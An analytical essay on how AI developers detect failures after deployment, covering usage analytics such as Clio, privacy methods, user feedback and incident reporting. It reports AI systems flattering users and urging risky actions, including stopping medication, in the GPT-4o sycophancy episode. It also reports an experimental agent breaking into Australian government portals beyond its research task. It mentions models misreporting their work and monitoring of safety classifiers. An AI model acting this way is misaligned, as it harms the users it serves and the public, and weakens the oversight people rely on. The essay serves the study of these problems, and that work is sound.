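Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It points out that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models had been capable of more. It also reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But product improvements could also explain the steady growth, and better models could explain the higher success rate.

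Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It warns against comparing this figure directly with the length of turns, because METR measures how long a person would need and an agent may finish the same work much faster. A bigger difficulty is that few companies would accept a 50% success rate from an agent working alone on their accounts. If we assume, crudely, that the chance of failure builds up at a constant rate as tasks get longer, such a model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about four minutes.

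Whether customers underuse a model depends on how reliable they need it to be. A programmer who can run tests and discard bad code may be able to delegate much more, while a payroll manager may already be giving the model as much autonomy as it can safely handle, or too much.

How much developers can learn from deep use depends more on its amount than on its share of all use. A million turns include about 1,000 in the longest 0.1%, and a later Anthropic study reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Developers of coding agents therefore have a reasonable chance of seeing failures that build up within a long run. Review has also thinned in real software work at the company that He and colleagues studied, though the company's statistics show little about the consequences.

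Fields other than software engineering provide much less evidence. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic estimated that 73% of calls had some human involvement (a figure it considers an upper bound) and that only 0.8% were irreversible. It found few actions that combined high risk with high autonomy, and suspected that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

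Failures outside software can also take longer to notice. A programmer can often find an error by running the code, but Pan and colleagues describe an agent for insurance approvals whose mistakes become clear only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

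## What developers can see through usage analytics

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes find mistakes without waiting for a customer to discover them. It can study usage telemetry, the data it collects automatically about how people use the model. Raw telemetry is a log of prompts, answers, tool calls and times. No team could read millions of messages a day, and many messages contain private or commercial secrets.

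Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed published account of how to turn usage logs into findings. It describes a system that uses Claude to sort conversations, so that analysts see patterns without reading the conversations themselves.

### From a raw log to a finding

Clio works in six steps.

1. **Sampling.** Clio takes a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow it by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it concerns American politics.
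2. **Extracting features.** A program counts the turns in each conversation. Claude identifies the language and describes what the user wanted in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
3. **Grouping.** Another model turns each description into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the descriptions into *k* groups.
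4. **Summarising.** Claude reads 50 descriptions from inside a group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and summary that distinguish the group from its neighbours.
5. **Removing small groups.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude then checks the remaining summaries and drops any that contain private information.
6. **Arranging the rest.** Claude gathers the groups into broader categories until a few dozen sit above thousands of specific ones. Analysts browse them as a tree or a map, which they can colour by another feature, such as language.

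Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a developer can afford large samples.

In an example from a public dataset, one person asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while adapting a language model. Clio put the request in a group about technical guidance on developing language models, and then in a top-level category called "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Each step protects the user by discarding detail. The final label shows roughly what the person wanted, but not whether the answer worked.

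In the second step, analysts can ask Claude a different question, such as whether the assistant did something the user had not requested. Clio would then group conversations by the model's behaviour, but someone first has to suspect that kind of failure.

### How accurately Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on another 19,488 chats about 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlap between the topics and to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which also lowered the quality of the test chats.

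Staff also checked the steps by hand. They judged 96% of 200 descriptions of real conversations to be accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

These results are good evidence that Clio can measure how common ordinary topics are. They are weaker evidence that it can pick out a new failure, because each topic in the main test had nearly 1,000 chats, and a new failure might appear in only a dozen. The most common error in the descriptions was that Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests when a conversation was long and covered several topics, usually keeping the more harmful ones. That bias helps analysts find misuse, but the descriptions could easily omit an inconspicuous mistake that an agent made in the middle of a long job.

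The privacy checks worked well by Anthropic's own measure. An automated checker found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, in 1.5% of the descriptions, and in none of the final group summaries. The checker was right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test cases.

### What Clio found that other monitoring missed

Clio is most useful for detecting abuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. It grouped many requests from different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff found and removed a coordinated network after investigating. Another group contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure. A third finding led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a simple text search, but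 Clio could still group their conversations because it compares meaning.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and staff compared the average rating in each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, staff found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. This method treats Claude's rating as the correct answer, so it cannot reveal a problem that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

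The use of Clio closest to iterative deployment came in October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did this, to look for risks they had not anticipated. According to Tamkin and colleagues, staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules, but the paper does not describe what they found. None of its detailed examples shows Claude misbehaving on an honest user's task. Clio has therefore been shown to work mainly for noticing misuse by people, while iterative deployment also depends on noticing the model's mistakes.

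Anthropic's later published analyses have mostly examined how people use Claude. In February 2025 the company launched its Economic Index with a sample of about a million conversations from seven days, filtered to those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic reports that its 2026 study of coding expertise applied privacy-preserving analysis to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

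Usage data from earlier models have also shaped the testing of a new one. Anthropic used groups of real conversations to generate 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which work Claude Mythos Preview preferred, according to the *Clio* entry in an online index to the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model). This is a narrow example, because the test was part of an assessment of the model's possible welfare.

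### Counting categories chosen in advance

Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT used classifiers to sort messages into a fixed list of categories. The researchers gave the classifiers a definition of each category and up to ten earlier messages as context. Software removed personal information before the messages were classified. The researchers checked the classifiers' labels against human judgement on a public dataset. "No member of the research team ever saw the content of user messages," according to a passage quoted by Harvard Business School's AI Institute.

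The researchers compared usage with people's jobs and education in a data clean room, a secure environment that accepts only pre-approved queries. It returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University.

A fixed list of categories makes it easy to compare one month with the next, and a classifier can count even a very rare behaviour if somebody has defined it. Clio can find categories nobody had thought of if enough conversations share them. Neither method is good at finding rare failures that nobody has anticipated.

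Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, add that OpenAI's approach preserves how features combine, such as which occupations ask which questions, while Clio does not. The difference is smaller in practice, because Clio's analysts can colour topic groups by language or another feature.

### Differential privacy and its price

Clio's protection depends on Claude following instructions to omit private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) objects that such protection is hard to define formally and may not hold if the model changes. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 research that found Clio vulnerable to reconstruction attacks, which try to recover private data from published results.

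Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Take two sets of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. A procedure *M*, which includes some randomness, turns a set of conversations into published results. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results *E*:

*Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ*

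Suppose the published results would have a 10% chance of mentioning a rare disease if a certain patient's conversation were not in the data. Adding the conversation can raise that chance to at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, or about 27% if ε is 1. The term δ allows a tiny increase beyond these limits. With a small ε, anyone reading the results learns little about whether the patient's conversation was in the data.

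Programmers usually meet the condition by adding random noise to counts. In a common scheme the noise is typically about 1/ε, which shifts a count by about 1 when ε is 1 and by about 10 when ε is 0.1. A group of 5,000 conversations is still easy to recognise at either value, but the noise may hide a group of 12 when ε is 0.1.

Urania, developed at Google, starts much as Clio does but adds noise when it places the centres of the groups, and again to the group sizes. It skips groups whose noisy size is below a threshold. For a sample of conversations from each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model then writes each summary from the most frequent keywords alone. Because the model writing the summaries never receives the conversations, the privacy guarantee does not depend on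 it leaving out private details.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified Clio on the same public chats and measured how much the two systems' topics overlapped. The table adds up the ε that Urania uses at each step, including 1 for group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Largest multiple allowed (e^ε) | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.907 |
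| Very low privacy | 17 | About 24 million | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | About 1.2 million | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | About 3,000 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | About 150 | 0.078 |

Moving from the loosest to the strictest private setting cut the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300 and removed nearly nine-tenths of the topic overlap. The first tightening removed only 11% of the summaries but cut the overlap by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. This is a problem when searching for new failures, because analysts would not know where to look again.

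Even at the strictest setting, one conversation can make a result up to about 150 times as likely. This is a worst-case limit, and actual leakage may be far smaller. Urania resisted Liu and colleagues' simple simulated attack better than the simplified Clio did. But the guarantee covers each conversation, not each person, so for somebody with ten conversations in the data, the exponent in the limit can be ten times as large.

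AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. That is weak evidence in Urania's favour, since both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 in another AI scoring exercise. Google has nonetheless used the method, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to people's requests for creating and editing images.

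SHIP, a newer method from Google Research and the University of Virginia, builds categories around the questions analysts want to answer. It then produces a table of artificial records whose statistics approximate those of the real ones. In tests on public conversations, an AI agent answered factual questions correctly 12.7 percentage points more often using SHIP's output than using output from the strongest competing method.

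SHIP's formula for the smallest visible category shows why detail and privacy conflict:

*threshold = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)*

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 5 and δ is one in a million, a category needs a noisy count of about 25 conversations to appear. When analysts want five features, each at three levels of detail, SHIP divides the same privacy allowance among 15 steps, which raises the noise almost fourfold and the threshold to about 100. Adding features or levels of detail therefore means a problem must appear in more conversations before analysts can see it.

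Chen and colleagues compensate by having a language model use its general knowledge to suggest categories that the threshold may have removed. This can restore an ordinary topic such as tax advice, but a failure that has never happened before is unlikely to be part of a model's general knowledge.

### New failures start small

Minimum group sizes create the same conflict. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study of conversations with its Bing Copilot chatbot, reports only figures that combine data from more than 200 users. If a developer sampled one million conversations and suppressed every group of fewer than 200 conversations, it would not see any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations.

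The rates that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT show what such a rule would hide. The table assumes each case occurs in a different conversation and that the analysis puts all the cases in one group.

| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 | Expected cases in one million | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content, GPT-5.1 | 2.0 | 20 | No |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 321 | Yes |
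| Calculator trick, GPT-5.4 | 35.2 | 352 | Yes |

Usage analytics are especially likely to miss new failures. A problem that starts at 10 cases per million conversations and doubles every month would take a little over four months to reach 200 per million. A developer that releases a model every seven weeks would have released two more by then.

Slow adoption makes this worse, because the new kind of use makes up little of the sample. If payroll jobs are 0.5% of the sample, there are 5,000 of them, and a fault has to affect 4% to reach 200 cases. The developer can instead draw a sample made up only of payroll jobs, as Anthropic did for computer use. That helps a lot once there are many such jobs. But in the earlier example of a 13-week release schedule, customers ran only 12,500 payroll jobs in time to inform the next model. Even if the developer analysed every one, a fault would have to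 affect 1.6% of them to reach 200 cases.

Anthropic does not apply the minimum group sizes or the final check for private information in its safety runs, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff review flagged conversations before acting on a group. For runs meant to produce general insights, Anthropic says that its employees have no access to raw conversations and that each finding must represent a meaningful diversity of users. The safety team therefore sees more detail, but the users concerned have less privacy, and Anthropic relies on access controls to limit the harm.

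Even without the minimum, Clio can miss a small problem because it still has to form a group around it, which depends on the number of groups, *k*. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they would indicate how much coordinated abuse could escape notice. Tamkin and colleagues assume an average of 100 conversations per group in their cost estimate. At that size, 20 similar failures may end up in groups about other subjects. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

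### Use that leaves the developer no record

Usage analytics systems don't capture some of the most informative use. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations from Clio, including from safety runs, because it has agreed not to retain their data. The 2024 paper's published results covered only consumer accounts, and the safety runs added a subset of API traffic. The Economic Index has since included API records. But customers with the strictest confidentiality needs, such as banks and hospitals, are also likely to be among those that give agents access to sensitive systems, so a developer may see very little work such as claims processing and a great deal of homework.

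Companies can also buy access to a model through another company's cloud service. If the cloud company runs the model and holds the logs, the developer learns only what its contract and the customer allow. Anthropic's paper refers only to "first-party" API traffic, meaning requests that customers send to Anthropic directly.

Developers cannot see how people use open-weight models such as GPT-2, which anyone can download and run privately. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. The gap may have changed, but a lag of that size is short compared with the time many companies need to adopt a model. If a bank takes six months to start using a new ability of a closed model, an equally capable open-weight model may already be running on private computers, where no developer can observe its failures.

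Finally, usage logs don't record what happens after a conversation ends. If Claude gives a user bad advice about a medicine, the log may include a polite thank-you but not the hospital visit a week later. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation of Clio, along with the difficulty of judging intent. Someone planning a crime may divide the work among several companies' models, and each company will see only a harmless part.

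### How developers could see more

Targeted classifiers are the simplest answer to the minimum-size problem, because they can check every conversation for a known failure and report a single case. A developer with 100 million conversations and a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 has about 2,000 cases to find, but a sample of one million conversations contains only about 20. Clio's comparison with Anthropic's classifiers shows how much classifiers can miss, even when staff know what to look for. The two methods work best together, because Clio can uncover a pattern large enough to form a group, and staff can then build a classifier to find rarer versions of it.

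Customers could analyze their own AI usage. An insurer that runs an open-weight model, or forbids the developer to keep its data, can log its agent's actions and later match them with complaints, refunds and overturned decisions. This would reveal harm that occurs after the conversation, which no developer's log contains. Anthropic published the main instructions that Clio gives Claude, so a company with enough traffic could build something similar and send the developer only the findings. However, a single insurer may never encounter a fault that appears once in 50,000 jobs. Customers also have little incentive to tell a supplier, or anyone else, about expensive mistakes.

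Developers can also ask individual users to share more. Anthropic interviews Claude users for research and tells participants that it may combine their answers with automated summaries of their use. It may also share the study data with outside researchers or journalists, subject to each participant's choices. Anthropic can learn from an interview whether somebody acted on Claude's advice and what happened afterwards. But the people who agree to interviews are probably not typical, and someone whose job an agent has quietly disrupted may not use Claude at all.

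Outside researchers may think of questions that a developer's staff would not ask, or would prefer not to. In spring 2026, a laboratory at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR designed and ran their own studies using Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The researchers had no access to raw conversations, and Anthropic reviewed the output before sharing it.

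Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article on a compliance website, reports that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the consumer product, and METR studied Claude Code. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API conversations. The arrangement does more to make the questions independent than to widen the data's coverage. In a sample of 250,000, a minimum group size of 200 would hide any pattern found in fewer than 1 in 1,250 conversations, a coarser limit than in the example of one million.

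## What users, researchers and regulators report from outside

A developer's logs stop when the conversation ends, but people outside the company can see what happens next and have four main ways to report it.

| Channel | Who has to notice what | Who receives it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | A user, that an answer was bad | The developer | Seconds to send, then as long as staff take to look |
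| Public complaint | A user, that something is worth posting about | Anyone who reads the post | Days if thousands complain at once, otherwise months or never |
| Incident database | A journalist, that AI played a part in some harm | The public | Some time after the news coverage, which may come months after the harm |
| Report required by law | The developer, that an event meets the legal definition | A public authority | Usually between 24 hours and 15 days after the developer discovers it |

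### Feedback buttons and a flattering update

Giving a thumbs-down takes almost no effort once users find the button. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to examine 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Twenty-four eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, then rated 12 products on 11 usability criteria. The common faults were buttons that were hard to find, unclear wording and too little attention to what users would gain by responding. The researchers also built a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. The study measured how easy the forms are to use, so it cannot show how many failures they miss.

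Even a perfect feedback button records only what the user thought of the answer. Users have no reason to complain about a wrong answer they believe, and may press thumbs-up on a harmful one they enjoy. In April 2025, this bias helped cause a failure in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy.

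OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, and that the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User approval also helped to hide the problem before launch, because the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

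The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI noticed because so many users were posting about the same problem, including cases in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI mentions both user feedback and its own monitoring, so the complaints may not have been the only warning.

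Several things made the response fast. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update reached them automatically. A single reply was often enough to reveal the fault. OpenAI also still had the old version and could restore it before understanding the cause.

### Reading complaints in bulk

Dai and colleagues point out that sycophancy was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and was easy to illustrate with a funny or alarming screenshot. Reports of a fault that affects a small group, or that makes a dull post, may never spread.

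In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google, looked for less prominent complaints in 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI, summarised them and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. The researchers derived these categories from the posts, not from an expert's list of harms. Some complaints rose suddenly after events on a platform. Others grew steadily, including those about agents that breached privacy or security, employers that adopted AI too early, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion. Outsiders can therefore detect some failures of deep integration without access to any developer's logs.

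The numbers are rough. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. They agreed with 70% of the acceptances, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts may not describe harm from AI, although a later sorting step should remove some of them. The model found 97% of the posts about harm in this sample, but in the full collection it rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. Adjusting for this lowers the share found to about 80%, an estimate that rests on one missed post in the sample.

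Rowe and colleagues also chose the communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. A community that complained heavily in early 2025 and then went quiet could have been left out, which would make complaints seem to grow faster than they did. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The data are better for discovering kinds of harm than for estimating how common each one is.

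### Harm that builds over months

Reddit posts also showed early signs of a problem that developed more slowly. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts about ChatGPT, which found that descriptions of therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Anyone looking for this change could have seen it almost as it happened. A year later, after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT.

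The people closest to a user may know nothing about such conversations. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how desperate she was. The friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations on Rottenberg's laptop months after her death.

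In September 2025 OpenAI announced a 120-day plan that included sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of trouble in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that Altman reported that month.

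| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fall in undesired responses since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% |

These figures count people who showed signs of distress or attachment, most of whom may have been struggling before they used ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change the estimates substantially, because these conversations are so rare that its detector also flags many harmless ones. OpenAI also decided what counted as an undesired response, and the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

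These estimates came seventeen months after GPT-4o's release. OpenAI announced only then that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It had already released GPT-5.

Later reports describe the harm more fully but do little to establish its causes. *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from Digital Trends, relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year. At least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o. OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

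OpenAI published its first report on teenage users the same month. They spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is little comfort, since the danger lies with the few heavy users. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, tested the safeguards with more than a dozen teenage accounts and found that alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders arrived late or never. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, but Common Sense Media said some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

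OpenAI took days to act on ChatGPT's flattery but more than a year to measure emotional reliance. Slow adoption cannot explain the difference, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in both cases. Flattery was visible in a single reply and annoyed people. Dependence takes time to develop, and a dependent user may value the conversations too much to complain.

### Turning reports into evidence

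Deaths and lawsuits eventually reach the incident databases. Rowe and colleagues report that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to gather incidents from world news and has catalogued more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors and holds over 1,600 reports. Both depend heavily on someone having already written about the harm.

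Dai and colleagues argue that collections of AI incidents are too broad to reveal how any one model behaves. One entry concerned police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use the software, so its developer can learn little from the entry about how the software fails. Counting incidents shows roughly how often different kinds of harm make the news.

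Their alternative is aggregated individual reporting, which has three parts:

- People affected by one particular AI system report their own bad experiences with it. They need not be its users, so a bank's rejected loan applicants could report on the algorithm that assessed them.
- An administrator combines the reports over time to find patterns. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.
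- Certain patterns lead to action, such as a warning to users or a return to the previous model.

The US system for reporting vaccine side effects already works this way. A single case of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine doesn't prove that the vaccine caused it, but health officials investigate when reports exceed the usual number. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. In one of their examples, hospital staff report errors made by an AI tool that takes notes during appointments. If the errors cluster around medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its clinicians and inform the developer.

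Suppose hospital staff usually report four errors a week by an AI tool that doctors use in appointments, and the number rises to 15 after an upgrade. If reports arrive independently, chance alone would produce a week that bad only about once in 50,000 weeks. The upgrade is the most obvious explanation, but an email reminding staff to report errors could have the same effect, as could a doubling of the number of appointments in which doctors use the tool. The hospital can check both of these explanations. An outside body that collects reports about ChatGPT would not know how many people had used it for a given task unless OpenAI told it, so it could notice a rise in complaints without knowing whether the model had become worse.

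### Eighty-three days to report a breach

All these channels depend on someone outside the developer encountering the model. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and nobody outside OpenAI noticed. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

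| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
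| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia. 10 September in Australia was 83 days later by either country's dates, though counting from the US date to the Australian one gives 84.

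OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation". The company had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI said that it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. It discovered the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs, which it did because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. The review also found activity on the websites of three other Australian agencies.

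More than half of the delay came before OpenAI found the breach, and another 29 days passed before it told Services Australia. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public statement in late September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

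OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company would now contact affected organisations immediately, even before it fully understood an incident. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company had just alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. Kwon also supported a legal duty to disclose such incidents.

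### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers to report some incidents.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Since January 2026 |
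| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | The state | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring | Usually 15 days, ten for a death and two for the gravest incidents | National authorities | The EU has postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 |

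A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the incident reports that the EU requires from developers of general-purpose models. Developers that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, but these count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic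 risk. New York's amended law largely follows California's approach.

The American laws would not cover the flattering update to GPT-4o, since flattery by itself is none of these things. They probably would not cover a user's suicide after months of conversation either. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death to which an AI system contributed indirectly, but the developer's reporting period starts only when it learns that its model was involved. In Rottenberg's case, even her family took months to learn that a model was involved.

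The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably would not have counted in California either. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches comes closest, but it is unclear whether that category covers an experimental model the developer never meant to release, and the report would go to Brussels instead of Canberra. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. New York's 72-hour limit would have ended on 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

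## Whether lessons from one model carry over to the next

Even when a developer learns of a failure within days, the lesson is useful only if it still applies to the next model. It often should, because developers train successive models by similar methods on similar data, and often start from the same base model, which is produced by the first and largest stage of training. A flaw that comes from one training signal is therefore likely to return until somebody removes that signal, as OpenAI found with the goblins. Capabilities have also tended to rise gradually, and once people understand a failure, they can test every later model for it.

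Google DeepMind makes the most detailed case for gradual gains in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The plan relies on an assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. If so, a developer can extend current trends, prepare for the abilities likely to come next, and test its precautions before a stronger model needs them. Iterative deployment helps because users are collectively likely to discover an ability that the developer missed.

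DeepMind's plan allows for some surprises, but a model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Surprises should be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each should be limited to a narrow ability, since serious harm usually requires several abilities at once. DeepMind cites research that predicted average results on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another study predicted broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 points.

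An error of 20 points could be the difference between an agent that no company would trust with its payroll and one that some would. Benchmarks also measure what a model can do, while many lessons from deployment concern what it does without being asked, such as misreporting its work. That behaviour may change abruptly even if ability grows smoothly.

DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity also doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow in calendar time. If AI takes over much of AI research, capabilities could jump within months and still rise smoothly relative to the research effort. DeepMind expects AI to do more of the safety work too, which could shorten the time a developer needs to understand and fix a failure. But customers' use builds up week by week, and a bank's security review may take three months however fast the laboratory works. Approximate continuity therefore does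 little to protect the feedback window from an acceleration like the one METR measured at Anthropic.

OpenAI supports the continuous view but is cautious about relying on earlier lessons. It called earlier insights "useful but not definitive" for new training methods as well as later models. In the same document, OpenAI described models that reason step by step before answering as a new paradigm, so the caution already applied to its own products.

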